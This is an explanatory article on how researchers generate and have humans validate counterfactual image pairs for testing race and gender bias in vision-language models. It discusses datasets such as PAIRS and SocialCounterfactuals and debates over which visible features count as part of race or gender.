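# Human validation of synthetic counterfactual image pairs used to test demographic bias in generative models

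## What a counterfactual image pair is and what the human check is for

A counterfactual image pair is two images that should differ only in one characteristic of the person they show, such as perceived race or gender. This characteristic is called the target attribute. Everything else a viewer can see, such as expression, clothing, pose and background, is a non-target attribute and should stay the same. Researchers use these pairs to test generative AI models for demographic bias, meaning output that changes with a person's apparent race, gender or other group. Some studies use a counterfactual set of more than two images, one for each value or combination of values (for example, a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman). A photographer can't photograph the same person with a different race or sex, so researchers generate the images with image models. These models make mistakes,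 so researchers usually ask people to check the results.

Suppose two images show the same person in hospital scrubs, except that the person looks like a man in one and a woman in the other. A researcher gives each image to a generative vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, and asks whether the person is a doctor or a nurse. The scrubs fit either answer. This example comes from PAIRS, the dataset in Fraser and Kiritchenko's *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024). They write that an unbiased model could decline to choose, choose at random, or rely on some other cue in the picture, in which case its answers should be the same for the man and the woman. All four models they tested tended to label the men as doctors and the women as nurses, although Fraser and Kiritchenko warn that their statistics for any single scenario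 are not robust.

Such a pair is used to probe a model for bias. If gender is the only difference between the images and the model's answer changes from "doctor" to "nurse", then gender explains the change. Models can also give different answers to the same image, so Fraser and Kiritchenko asked each question three times. The method of changing one attribute and comparing the results is older than image models. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, illustrates it with a hiring study in which faculty members received identical résumés for a lab manager's job, some under the name John and some under the name Jennifer, and were significantly more likely to favor John. A researcher can change the name on a résumé and leave the rest alone, but changing gender in an image means redrawing part of the picture.

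### Why ordinary photographs are not enough

Comparing a model's answers on ordinary photographs of men and women in scrubs would be simpler but would not isolate the effect of gender, because the people in the photographs would also differ in other ways. Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, give an example from a set of parliamentarians' portraits that researchers had used to test gender classifiers. Very few of the men had long hair, and almost none of the light-skinned women had short hair. If a classifier makes more errors on one group, the cause could be skin color or hair. When Balakrishnan and colleagues varied these attributes separately on synthetic faces, they found biases by gender, hair length, age and facial hair, whereas the photograph-based method indicated biases by gender and skin color.

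Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, draw the problem as a small causal graph with two routes from gender to the model's output:

- gender → output
- gender → background → output

"Background" here means every visible feature other than gender, including objects and colors. The arrow from gender to background means that men and women appear in different settings in the collection, not that gender produces a background. The researcher wants to measure the direct route, but comparing photographs measures both routes together.

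Hirota and colleagues found evidence of the second route when they trained classifiers to guess a person's gender from images stripped of most information. In four widely used collections of real photographs, classifiers given only a list of the objects in the scene guessed correctly 71 to 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Classifiers shown only the surroundings, with the person blacked out, guessed correctly 58 to 66% of the time.

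The effect on a bias score follows from basic probability. Write *o* for an output such as "doctor", *g* for gender and *b* for background. Then, adding up over all backgrounds,

p(*o* | *g*) = Σ p(*o* | *g*, *b*) × p(*b* | *g*)

The first factor on the right describes the model, and the second describes the collection of photographs. A hypothetical model might ignore gender and answer "doctor" for 70% of people in a consulting room and 30% of people on a ward. If 80% of the men in the collection are in consulting rooms, but only 20% of the women, the model will call 62% of the men doctors and 38% of the women. This gap of 24 percentage points comes from the collection, not from gender bias in the model. Other proportions could hide a real bias. A valid counterfactual pair keeps *b* fixed, so the comparison becomes p(*o* | man, *b*) − p(*o* | woman, *b*), which is zero for this model.

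Real models respond to the surroundings. When Hirota and colleagues masked 10% of the objects in the photographs, the gender bias score of one vision-language model, LLaVA-OneVision, shifted by an average of 20%. This is a relative change, which looks large when the starting score is small, but it still indicates that part of the score came from the scene. In a more direct comparison, *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed people's salaries, first from an existing collection of uncontrolled photographs and then from photographs in which only the face had been edited. On a scale where zero means that a group's answers match the overall distribution, the scores were 7.5 for women and 11.7 for men with the uncontrolled photographs, and 4.2 and 4.7 with the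 edited ones. The two collections show different people in different scenes, so the tighter control may not fully explain the drop. On a question about education, the scores for race rose in some cases and fell in others.

Hirota and colleagues consider a benchmark free of such correlations infeasible, partly because image generators introduce biases of their own. They recommend reporting how sensitive a bias score is to non-gender features rather than switching to generated images. The generators' biases are a serious objection to counterfactual pairs, because a generator trained on ordinary photographs may reproduce the link between gender and background in the images meant to remove it. People can check for this in a given dataset, at least in part, by looking at the images.

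### The two conditions

A valid pair has to meet two conditions:

1. The target attribute has visibly changed.
2. The non-target attributes are the same as before.

Jung, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, gave their annotators almost exactly these two criteria. Research on counterfactual image generation calls them "effectiveness" and "minimality". *Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) defines effectiveness as whether the intended change succeeded, and minimality as whether the image differs only in that respect.

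A pair can fail the first condition and still fully meet the second. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which a model that always returns the original image is useless but gets the best possible score on two of the evaluation's three metrics. Milder versions occur in practice. The editing method in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) keeps the original features when asked to add a beard to a woman's face, because bearded women are rare in its training photographs. Success can also depend heavily on the attribute. In *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026), a classifier scored edited faces from 0 to 1 on whether they showed the requested attribute. One method, FlowEdit, scored 0.866 for apparent youth and 0.039 for baldness.

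The opposite failure is a convincing change of the target attribute that brings something else with it. Jung and colleagues edited celebrity photographs with InstructPix2Pix, a model that follows written editing instructions, and found that it tended to remove makeup when it altered feminine features. The person's apparent sex changed as intended, and so did the makeup. (Whether makeup should count as part of the change is itself a matter of dispute.)

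These failures distort a bias test in different ways. If the target attribute did not change, the tested model receives two images of nearly the same person and gives nearly the same answer, so it looks less biased than it is. If a non-target attribute changed, the measured bias can be too high or too low, depending on what changed and how the model responds to it.

Some non-target differences do more harm than others. If the lighting is slightly brighter on the woman in half of the pairs and on the man in the other half, it adds noise that should roughly cancel out over many pairs. But if the woman smiles in most pairs and the man does not, adding more pairs will not cancel out the difference. A confound is a non-target difference that, like the smile, goes with the target attribute across pairs and can affect the model's output. Annotators who judge one pair at a time may regard each smile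 as trivial and never notice the pattern. A leftover difference is any non-target difference that remains after checking, whether or not it forms a pattern.

### How researchers make pairs

One approach starts with two prompts that differ in a word or two, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". An image generator can produce quite different pictures if it is given each prompt separately. Howard, Madasu and colleagues (2023) note in *SocialCounterfactuals* that replacing "Hispanic female" with "Asian male" in a prompt about a doctor may also change the background. A technique called Prompt-to-Prompt reduces this problem. Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over many steps. At each step the model computes attention maps, which link the words of the prompt to regions of the image. Prompt-to-Prompt reuses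 the maps from the first image while the model makes the second, so that the second keeps the layout of the first.

The researcher has to choose how many steps the two images share their maps for. Sharing them for too many steps can keep the target attribute from appearing, while sharing them for too few lets the rest of the scene change, which is the approach's typical failure. The best setting varies by prompt, so Howard and colleagues generated 100 candidates for each set, with the shared portion chosen at random between 10 and 90% of the steps, and filtered them automatically. They kept about 171,000 of about 5.4 million images.

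A second approach starts with an existing photograph and a written instruction. In *InstructPix2Pix*, Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022) used more than 450,000 generated before-and-after image pairs to train a model that makes such edits. The user can separately adjust how closely the result follows the instruction and how closely it resembles the original photograph. Brooks and colleagues describe these as competing goals, because a stronger edit means less similarity to the input. The typical failure is an edit that changes more of the image than the user wanted or follows associations in the training data. In one of their examples, instructions to make people look like doctors or flight attendants also affected apparent gender. The reverse would be a problem for the scrubs test, because an editor that associates gender with profession could add a stethoscope while changing a woman into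 a man, which would give the tested model a good reason to answer "doctor".

The third approach is to edit only the face. Chen and colleagues took 48 photographs of people at work and used a Google image editor to produce ten versions of each, one for each combination of five races and two genders. Their prompt was to change only the face and keep the background, pose, clothing, expression and approximate age. They used no mask to enforce this, but the changes were still mostly in the face, with an average difference between images about six times as large inside the face region as outside it.

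Errors here tend to occur in the face itself or where it meets the rest of the picture. An automated check by Chen and colleagues found that 12.1% of the images had a different expression from the one most common among versions of the same photograph. A new face can also look out of place on the unchanged body, and some edits also changed the hair or collar. A check of backgrounds and clothing could easily miss a changed expression, which could plausibly affect answers to a question such as which person seems safer to approach.

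### Pair generator and tested model

The scrubs example uses two generative models. The pair generator is the image model that makes the pictures, and the tested model is the vision-language model that answers "doctor" or "nurse". An error by the pair generator is a flaw in the experiment, and the purpose of the human check is to catch it before it is mistaken for bias in the tested model.

Sometimes the model under test also makes the counterfactual images, as in TIBET, a method that Shukla describes for finding bias in text-to-image models. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested image editors by giving them portraits with instructions such as showing the person as a cleaner. None of the instructions asked for a change of race or gender. They looked for two failures: "soft erasure", where the editor barely carries out the instruction, and "stereotype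 replacement", where it changes the person's apparent race or gender.

These correspond closely to the two conditions for a valid pair, but in studies like that of Seo and colleagues, the human judgments are part of the measurement. A researcher building a probe for a vision-language model would discard a portrait if the subject's race had changed by accident. Seo and colleagues count that portrait as a finding, because discarding it would remove the bias they set out to measure.

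### What annotators contribute

An annotator is a person who labels images according to instructions. Annotators are especially important for synthetic faces because there is no real person whose gender or age a researcher could look up. Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that "gender" in a synthetic face can only mean the gender observers perceive. They generally avoided automatic classifiers because a classifier's own biases could affect the test. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) applies the same principle on a larger scale, with 555,000 human annotations of 48,000 pairs of synthetic faces.

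People can only report differences they notice. Fraser and Kiritchenko acknowledge that their images may contain small differences that are imperceptible or unimportant to humans but still affect a model. They argue that if such perturbations increase a model's bias, that is also a problem. This is a reasonable criticism of the model, but it does not show that the model reacted to gender, because it could have reacted to something else that differed between the images, such as a wall.

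Researchers also report how much annotators disagree. Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Cohen's kappa is the amount by which their agreement exceeds what their label frequencies would produce by chance, divided by the largest possible excess. Both measure consistency between annotators rather than the share of pairs that are valid. For example, two annotators who reject every pair in a dataset have a raw agreement of 100%.

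## Which visible differences count as part of race or gender

An annotator judging whether only gender changed between two images first needs to know what gender includes. If the woman in one image has long hair and the man in the other has short hair, the haircut could be part of the intended change or a mistake. The annotator can't tell which by looking more closely, so someone has to decide in advance which visible features belong to the target attribute.

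A narrow definition limits the target attribute to the bodily features from which viewers infer race or gender, mostly in the face, such as skin color or the jawline. Hair length, makeup and clothing are non-target attributes and must stay the same. A broad definition also includes the signals that a particular society associates with a group, so the two images in a pair may, and sometimes must, differ in haircut and makeup.

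### Features that are hard to place

Jung and colleagues used a mostly narrow definition for their edited celebrity photographs. They wrote "sex" instead of "gender" because they meant visible biological traits, and they chose nine: the hairline, facial hair, the Adam's apple, skin texture, lip fullness, and the shape of the jaw, chin, brow and cheekbones. They did not include hair length.

They then added makeup as a tenth feature, while stating that it is not a sex characteristic. Their image editor often removed it, and they did not want to lose pairs for that reason alone. This compromise is practical, but a tested model that responds to lipstick could appear to respond to sex.

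Facial hair grows on the body, but men also choose whether to shave it. Jung and colleagues count facial hair as part of sex, whereas Balakrishnan and colleagues varied it separately from gender on their synthetic faces. If every man in a dataset had a beard and no woman did, the beard would be part of the intended change under the first approach and a confound under the second.

Clothing can be hard to separate from gender or race, so keeping it the same in both images can spoil a comparison. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, discusses an example from the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann in which a man and a woman come to a job interview in the same dress. This is a poor test of gender discrimination because the dress is conventional only on the woman. Clothing can also affect perceived race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in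 *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, cite an experiment in which people were more likely to categorize a person as white in high-status clothing and as Black in low-status clothing. An edited face could therefore meet the first condition for a valid pair in one outfit and fail it in another.

Hair texture falls on the other side of the line from hair length. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, list it with skin color and eye form among the features that a biological conception of race relies on. Under a narrow definition of race, then, an edit that changes the face but leaves the hair as it was may be incomplete. (People also straighten and curl their hair, so texture in a photograph is partly a matter of style.)

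Skin color alone is not a substitute for race either, so a pair that differs only in skin tone tests only the response to skin tone. In their lecture slides *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, Wasow and Sen (2025) report that skin tone explains more economic variation than ethnoracial categories do in Haiti, while the categories play a larger role in Guatemala.

### Hair length as a latent attribute

Jung and colleagues show what a narrow test can miss. They use a structural causal model, which is a diagram of what causes what. In their diagram, three latent attributes (properties of the person that lie behind the picture) each produce one part of the image:

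- *A*, the sensitive attribute (here sex) → jawline, facial hair and similar features
- *Y*, the attribute a classifier should predict (here whether the person is blond) → hair color
- *G*, a third attribute (here hair length) → the visible length of the hair

*A* and *G* tend to occur together, but *A* does not cause *G*. For Jung and colleagues, a counterfactual image changes *A* and keeps everything *A* does not cause. A valid pair therefore keeps the same hair length, so a test using such pairs cannot detect a bias that works through hair length.

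Suppose a classifier wrongly labels as blond 20% of non-blond people with long hair and 5% of those with short hair, regardless of their faces. In a hypothetical collection, 80% of the non-blond women have long hair, compared with 10% of the non-blond men. The classifier will then mislabel 17% of these women and 6.5% of these men. It still passes the counterfactual test, because both images in every pair have the same hair length and get the same label.

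The theorem limits such gaps for a classifier whose prediction never changes when only *A* changes. Among people with the same true value of *Y*, the rates at which men and women receive a given prediction can differ by at most the largest change that *G* alone can make to the prediction, averaged over the ways *Y* can look in an image. In the example, hair length alone can change the error rate by 15 percentage points, so the gap cannot exceed 15 points. The actual gap is 10.5 points.

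The proof starts with a classifier that passes the test. Such a classifier ignores the parts of the image that come from *A*, so its predictions depend only on the parts that come from *Y* and *G*. Under the model, the part from *Y* has the same distribution for men and women with the same true *Y*. Any remaining gap must come from differences in *G*, and an average difference in hair length cannot affect predictions more than the most extreme difference.

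The gap can be much smaller than its upper bound. For example, a classifier that is very sensitive to hair length would have a small gap if men and women in the collection wore their hair at similar lengths. Jung and colleagues also assume that nothing in the model connects sex with the attribute to be predicted, although most of the blond people in their celebrity photographs are women.

They tested the idea by training classifiers to recognize blond hair. To measure the effect of hair length, they painted strokes by hand on 160 photographs and used a diffusion model to turn the strokes into longer hair, or into background where the hair should be shorter. The group gap in the table is the largest difference between men and women in how often they receive a given prediction, among people with the same true hair color.

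| Training method | Predictions that change with sex | Group gap, in percentage points | Predictions that change with hair length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.3% | 47.1 | 15.3% |
| Training to treat both images in a pair alike | 2.5% | 51.0 | 20.4% |
| The method Jung and colleagues propose | 4.4% | 13.2 | 10.9% |

Training on counterfactual pairs made the classifier much better at the counterfactual test but did not reduce the group gap, which rose by about four points, within the variation between training runs. The classifier also became more sensitive to hair length. Jung and colleagues presume that a model that can no longer use one easy cue relies more on another. Their own method reduced the gap considerably by also training the classifier to imitate an ordinarily trained one, which depends less on hair length. The experiment involved only image classifiers, but a vision-language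 model could plausibly pass a narrow test and still treat groups unequally for the same reason.

All of this depends on the claim that sex does not cause hair length. Jung and colleagues say they chose hair length intuitively, and they later suggest a more systematic way to find such attributes, which is to measure how well a simple classifier can read an attribute from the trained model's internal features and how strongly the attribute is associated with sex. Hats, bangs and hair length qualified, but pale skin did not. Neither measurement can show whether sex causes the attribute.

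One could reasonably argue that gender norms cause women in these photographs to have longer hair. Hair length would then be an effect of gender, a valid counterfactual would have to change it, and the theorem would no longer apply. Jung and colleagues avoid this problem by defining sex as a set of bodily traits, such as having a beard. Under that definition, it is plausible that sex does not affect hair length, but this claim depends on the definition and so can't also be used to justify it.

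### Can race or gender be separated into parts?

Narrow tests make sense if race and gender consist of parts that researchers can vary one at a time. Sen and Wasow (2016) defend this view of race in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*. Wasow (2015), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox*, quotes a summary of their work that lists skin color, neighborhood, language and socioeconomic status among the parts. Researchers can't randomly assign a person's race, but they can expose people to a racial cue and measure how they respond. This is one of the two designs Sen and Wasow recommend, and an edited face fits it well. In the lecture slides, they advise picking an element that is relevant to the research question and possible to manipulate.

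Pepinsky (2014), in *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality*, endorsed the approach but suspected that these designs change the conditions under which people encounter race, not race itself or the elements that make it up. Weinberger adds that the "bundle of sticks" metaphor does not explain which elements belong in the bundle. It therefore would not help an annotator decide whether makeup counts as part of gender.

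Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, make a more fundamental objection. They distinguish causal relations, in which one thing brings about another, from constitutive relations, in which one thing is part of what makes another what it is. In their main example, Catholicism, an individual Catholic can skip Mass or doubt that the pope is infallible, but these practices and beliefs are part of what makes the religion what it is, not separate effects of it. If all Catholics gave up Sunday Mass for Saturday services at a temple, the religion would have changed, but a causal diagram would show the same religion with one altered effect.

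Hu and Kohler-Hausmann believe that sex works in the same way. They consider the fact that more men than women apply to math departments part of what sex means as a social status. They compare this with attached earlobes, which have no social meaning. Rejecting an applicant because of attached earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but it would lack what makes sex discrimination distinctively wrong. Their argument is about causal diagrams, but it also applies to edited photographs. A jawline matters to a bias test because of what people associate with it, and a definition of gender that lists only jawlines and brow ridges leaves those associations out.

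Kasirzadeh and Smart ask what race would have to be for a researcher to replace a Latina applicant with an otherwise identical white one. Racial skeptics deny that races exist, so there would be nothing to replace. Constructivists understand race partly through relations of power between groups, and editing one person's features does not alter those relations. That leaves race as a set of biological attributes, which Kasirzadeh and Smart consider a scientifically outdated view. They also point out that "otherwise identical" is vague, because possible counterparts resemble the original person in different respects and choosing among them involves a value judgment. Annotators face a similar but smaller problem when they are unsure whether a different haircut counts as part of the change in race or gender.

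A common reply is that these tests concern perceived race. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, proposed that such studies focus on perceptions of traits rather than the actual traits. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that people disagree about what they perceive as race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) distinguish a thin view of perceiving race from a thick one. In the thin view, the observer registers something like skin color or ancestry. In the thick view, perceiving race also brings expectations that affect how the observer interprets everything else.

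Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine prosecutors reading that a Black suspect and a white suspect were both arrested in Brownsville, a largely Black neighborhood in Brooklyn. The location is the same, but the prosecutors may find it expected for the Black suspect and surprising for the white one. Lipstick has a similar effect in a photograph, since it is ordinary on a woman and conspicuous on a man. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that researchers have to say which features belong to the perception of race. Those features should differ between the two cases, and all others should stay the same. Holding one of those features constant would remove part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

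### What a narrow test can still show

In the best reply to these objections, Weinberger argues that an experiment can test for discrimination by changing a signal of race, without changing anyone's race. Weinberger borrows another of Kohler-Hausmann's examples, a society in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the sidewalk for them. Giving a cape and stick to someone who is not a Royal would be a good way to find out whether people on the sidewalk treat Royals differently, though it would not explain why Royals are privileged.

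Asking annotators whether the target attribute has visibly changed serves the same purpose as the name survey in Bertrand and Mullainathan's hiring experiment. They sent employers résumés under names that people associate with Black or white applicants. They chose the names from birth records, then surveyed people about how they perceived them. They excluded some names that are much more common among Black Americans, such as Maurice and Jerome, because respondents did not perceive them that way. Rose (2022) makes a related recommendation that discrimination research measure differences in perceived social identity between people instead of relying on race as recorded in the data.

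Hu and Kohler-Hausmann anticipate part of this reply. They write that a researcher can study the effect of bare cues, but that this is a different study from one about the perceived category. That is a fair point, which the researcher can address by describing the study accurately. "The model's answer changed when we altered these facial features and kept the hair, makeup and clothing" is a meaningful finding about the tested model. It does not depend on whether race is a cause, a question on which *Causal Agnosticism About Race* recommends withholding judgment. The thick view may even make the finding more interesting. If a few changed facial features lead a model to interpret the same scrubs differently, the associations responsible are in the model, and a bias probe is meant to detect such associations.

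A performance staged by academics after the first presidential debate of 2016 illustrates the limits of this reply. A man played Hillary Clinton and a woman played Donald Trump, with the same words and gestures. Many audience members reacted more negatively to the male Clinton than they had to the real one, and some wondered why he smiled so much. People interpret a smile differently on a man and a woman, so this reaction doesn't necessarily mean that Clinton's gender had not hurt her. A fairer version might have the male Clinton smile less, but then it is hard to say which other gestures should change. Weinberger accepts that when the list of signals has no clear end, claims about discrimination lose a clear causal meaning.

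A photograph probably falls between the résumé and the debate. It contains many more signals than a name does, but an annotator can still list most of them. A narrow test is most informative when it finds a change in the model's answers. If it finds none, the model could still treat men and women differently because of their hair.

### One edit under two definitions

Suppose the original photograph shows a woman in scrubs with shoulder-length hair and lipstick. An image editor turns her into a man and also shortens the hair and removes the lipstick.

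| Feature | Original | Edited image | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jawline, brow ridge, facial hair | Looks female | Looks male | Correct change | Correct change |
| Hair length | Shoulder-length | Short | Error | Correct change |
| Makeup | Lipstick | None | Error | Correct change |
| Scrubs, pose, expression, background | – | Same as original | Correctly preserved | Correctly preserved |
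| Result | | | **Fail** | **Pass** |

The results reverse if the editor changes only the face. The second image then shows a man with stubble, shoulder-length hair and lipstick. The pair passes under the narrow definition, because every non-target attribute is the same. It fails under a broad definition that requires conventional signals to match, so the broad definition is not always more lenient. The change is incomplete by that standard, and the pair also compares a woman who follows convention with a man who doesn't, a difference the tested model might respond to.

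The two pairs also support different conclusions. If a vision-language model calls the woman a nurse and the man a doctor in the first pair, the change in appearance as a whole affected the answer, but the researcher cannot tell whether the face or the haircut caused it. The same result in the second pair shows that facial features had an effect, at least for people with long hair and lipstick. A researcher could separate the two effects by making four images, with each face shown in both styles of hair and makeup.

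Annotators with different definitions in mind will disagree about both pairs even if they notice the same things, and looking more carefully will not resolve the disagreement. Written instructions can prevent this by listing which features must change, which must stay the same and which may do either, as makeup could for Jung and colleagues. Asking about each feature separately also helps. If annotators record that the hair length changed, a later researcher can apply either definition to their answers, which isn't possible if they record only that the pair was "incorrect".

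## Checks made by the dataset's own authors

The simplest way to check counterfactual images is for their makers to look through them. The makers already know what each image should show, so they need no training. But they have a stake in the result, and outsiders can judge how strict they were only if they publish their criteria and counts. Fraser and Kiritchenko inspected every image in PAIRS. Howard and colleagues labeled a sample of SocialCounterfactuals. Phillip Howard and Kathleen Fraser later worked with Xin Su on a third dataset, Cultural Counterfactuals, which they released in March 2026. They checked a sample of its images.

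### Differences that seemed irrelevant

Fraser and Kiritchenko made PAIRS in 2023 with Midjourney, a commercial image generator. They started each scenario with one acceptable picture, such as a person cooking dinner, and used Midjourney's "variation" command to make similar pictures of a person with a different gender or skin tone. They repeated this until they had a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man in each of 50 scenarios, or 200 images in total. Twenty scenarios show ambiguous occupations and 20 show everyday activities. The other ten show something a viewer could mistake for a crime, such as a person in a ski mask who might be a skier or a robber.

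Fraser and Kiritchenko then checked by hand that the four images in each scenario were highly similar apart from gender and race. Midjourney always left small differences in the background and details. They accepted differences they judged irrelevant to how a human observer would interpret the image. Because they checked the whole dataset, there is no sampling error, but the result depends on how they applied this rule. In describing the check, they do not report how many people took part, how many images they rejected or how often the checkers disagreed.

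Which differences are irrelevant depends on what the researcher will ask the tested model. Fraser and Kiritchenko used the everyday scenarios for five questions about social status, including whether the person is wealthy or poor and whether they live in the inner city or the suburbs. In a hypothetical pair, one cook might have a marble countertop and the other a laminate one. Both images show a person cooking dinner, so the pair could pass, but the countertop is evidence about wealth. Fraser and Kiritchenko mention a business suit and expensive jewelry as cues that could make one answer more likely. A stricter check would give the annotators the questions and ask whether any visible difference is relevant to one of them.

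They defend the remaining differences by arguing that a model has a problem anyway if tiny changes increase its bias. This assumes that the model is already biased, but a remaining difference can also make an unbiased model look biased.

The size of PAIRS makes this a practical concern. For the occupation questions, Fraser and Kiritchenko scored each answer as 1 for the male-dominated occupation, −1 for the female-dominated one and 0 for anything else, and then compared the averages for men and women. Each average covers 120 answers but only 40 images, because they asked each question three times. Imagine a model that ignores gender and picks an occupation based on incidental details, so that it is equally likely to choose either one for a given image and repeats its choice every time. The gap between its two averages would have a standard deviation of

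√(1/40 + 1/40) ≈ 0.22

A gap of 0.4 would therefore be unremarkable even if gender had no effect. Treating the 120 answers as independent would give a standard deviation of only 0.13 and make the same gap look like strong evidence of a gender effect. Asking more times does not help, because the details are the same each time. For the crime questions, with 20 images per race, the standard deviation would be 0.32.

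All four tested models leaned in the same direction on occupations, which is unlikely if incidental details affect each model differently. But a detail could also push all four the same way. In *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, Howard, Su and Fraser (2026) showed models the same person in different settings and asked what values the person holds. All six models in their main comparison associated values such as deference and order more with high-income settings than with low-income ones, the reverse of the pattern in survey data. They note that this agreement is evidence against random noise but can't rule out a flaw in the images, since every model saw the same ones. They therefore repeated the test with a written description of the setting instead of an image, so that a flaw in the images couldn't affect the answers. The pattern became weaker on average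 but remained in three of the four models whose answers they could analyze.

Zhao and Yamasaki (2025) tested closed-source vision-language models on image pairs that differed in one attribute validated as irrelevant to the question. Changes in the surroundings or in social behavior distorted the models' decisions more than demographic changes did. These changes were deliberate and probably larger than the differences Midjourney left in PAIRS. Still, the results make it hard to assume that a difference is harmless because it is irrelevant to the correct answer.

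Researchers could also measure, as a baseline, how much the answers vary when the target attribute stays the same. Howard and colleagues (2026) compared how much a model's list of values changed between settings with how much it changed within one setting. For LLaVA-v1.6 and Molmo-7B, the variation within a setting accounted for at least 98% of the apparent sensitivity. For Qwen2.5-VL it accounted for almost none, but they ran that model with its randomness set close to zero, so repeated answers to one image would hardly differ. This baseline measures randomness in the answers, not the effect of leftover differences between images. To measure that effect in PAIRS, a researcher could use the variation command to make two images of the same white man in scrubs and see how often the answer changes.

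### Images that match their captions

For SocialCounterfactuals, Howard and colleagues labeled 100 randomly chosen sets of images that vary race and gender. Each set has 12 images, one for each combination of six races and two genders, for a total of 1,200. Before applying the last of their automated filters, they found that 90.8% of these images correctly showed the occupation, gender and race in the caption.

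| Label | Share of the 1,200 images |
|---|---|
| Correct | 90.8% |
| Gender not discernible, usually because the person faces away | 5.2% |
| No woman, although the caption specified one | 2.2% |
| Person completely out of frame or focus | 1.0% |
| No man, although the caption specified one | 0.8% |

They saw no images of the wrong race, but gender errors were more common for some races than others. The next table gives the number of errors per 100 images for each combination of race and gender.

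| Error | White | Black | Indian | Asian | Middle Eastern | Latino |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to show a woman | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 5 |
| Failed to show a man | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Stable Diffusion failed to show a woman in 12% of the images it generated that were meant to show a Middle Eastern woman, compared with 3% for women of the other five races combined. The overall accuracy of 90.8% does not show this difference, which could distort a comparison between races. Suppose a tested model treats men and women differently by 50 percentage points, whatever their race. If 12% of the supposed Middle Eastern women are men, the measured gap for Middle Eastern people will be 44 points. For Indian people, with an error rate of 1% for each gender, it will be 49 points. The image errors would make the model look less sexist toward Middle Eastern people.

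Howard and colleagues compared gender bias between races, using models that retrieve images to match a caption. Their main results come from the images before the last two filters. They repeated the analysis on the filtered images and found largely the same trends, which suggests that these errors did not drive their overall findings.

Howard and colleagues report that 97.5% of the images were correct after the last filter, the average of 99% for men and 96% for women. The same two percentages appear in a table on gender detection, as the shares of images classified as male and female that were classified correctly. That table covers 1,138 images, the number left if 62 of the original 1,200 (5.2%) had no discernible gender. If the 97.5% comes from this table, it describes only how well gender matched in images where it was visible, and the share of fully correct images could be lower. Howard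 and colleagues don't report how many people labeled the images or how often the labelers agreed. They acknowledge that their manual labeling could reflect an annotator's biases about race and gender.

A more basic limitation is that the checks compared each image with its caption, not with the other images in its set. This tested whether the target attribute was visible, but not whether everything else stayed the same.

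When generating images of football players, for example, Stable Diffusion showed white, Black and Latino players playing American football, but Indian, Asian and Middle Eastern players playing soccer. Howard and colleagues suspect that this is because people in many countries call soccer "football". Each image can match its caption, since it shows a football player of the right race and gender, but the set is confounded because the sport changes with race. If a vision-language model estimated a higher salary for the white player than for the Indian player, it might be responding to race or to the difference in pay between the two sports.

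Howard and colleagues noticed this in a separate review of images of each occupation. "Football player" is still in the final list of 158 occupations, but "midwife" and "maid", for which the generator failed to produce men in the images they examined, are not. This fits the purpose of the last filter, which tested whether race and gender were recognizable and so would not have caught a change of sport.

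The same review found other problems that a caption check could easily miss. Farmers of every race had darker skin than people in other occupations, which could make the intended racial differences less clear. In pictures of hairdressers, the generator often gave the requested race to the client, so a model asked about the hairdresser would judge the wrong person.

Some occupations were also hard to identify. Accountants, economists, bankers and attorneys all appeared as people in formal clothes. For these images, "correct" can mean little more than that nothing in the picture contradicted the caption. Howard and colleagues say this should not matter much because they measure bias separately for each occupation, and that seems right. Twelve people in similar suits can be a valid counterfactual set even if nobody can guess their job. An easily identified job also doesn't guarantee a valid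 set, since the football players do not form one.

### The same person in different places

Cultural Counterfactuals keeps the person the same and changes the background, which has to stay fixed in PAIRS. Howard, Su and Fraser generated 7,200 pictures of people and used an image editor to insert the people into real photographs of places. The target attribute is the religion, nationality or income level that the place suggests. For example, the same woman might appear in a church, a mosque and a Hindu temple, and any change in her appearance would be an error.

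| Type of setting | Images per set | Sets | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 6 | 5,163 | 30,978 |
| Nationality | 8 | 2,669 | 21,352 |
| Income | 3 | 2,499 | 7,497 |

*Cultural counterfactuals* calls its final dataset "human-validated". After automated filters had removed or replaced failed images, the researchers reviewed 100 random images for each type of setting. They also labeled an equal number of images by religion, nationality or income. Even if the two sets did not overlap, people looked at only about 1% of the dataset, so "human-validated" describes a sample. The paper reports that the review confirmed that the filtering worked, but gives no error rate or agreement figure.

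Labeling the setting is a sensible test of whether the target attribute is visible. It can catch a known failure, in which the inserted person covers the part of the background that identifies the place and the annotator cannot tell, for example, a temple from a church. But like the caption check, it can miss other differences between the images in a set. The income settings come from Dollar Street, a collection of household photographs from 63 countries. If the low-income home in a set is in one country and the high-income home is in another, both labels can be right even though nationality changes along with income. An annotator would have to see the images side by side to notice.

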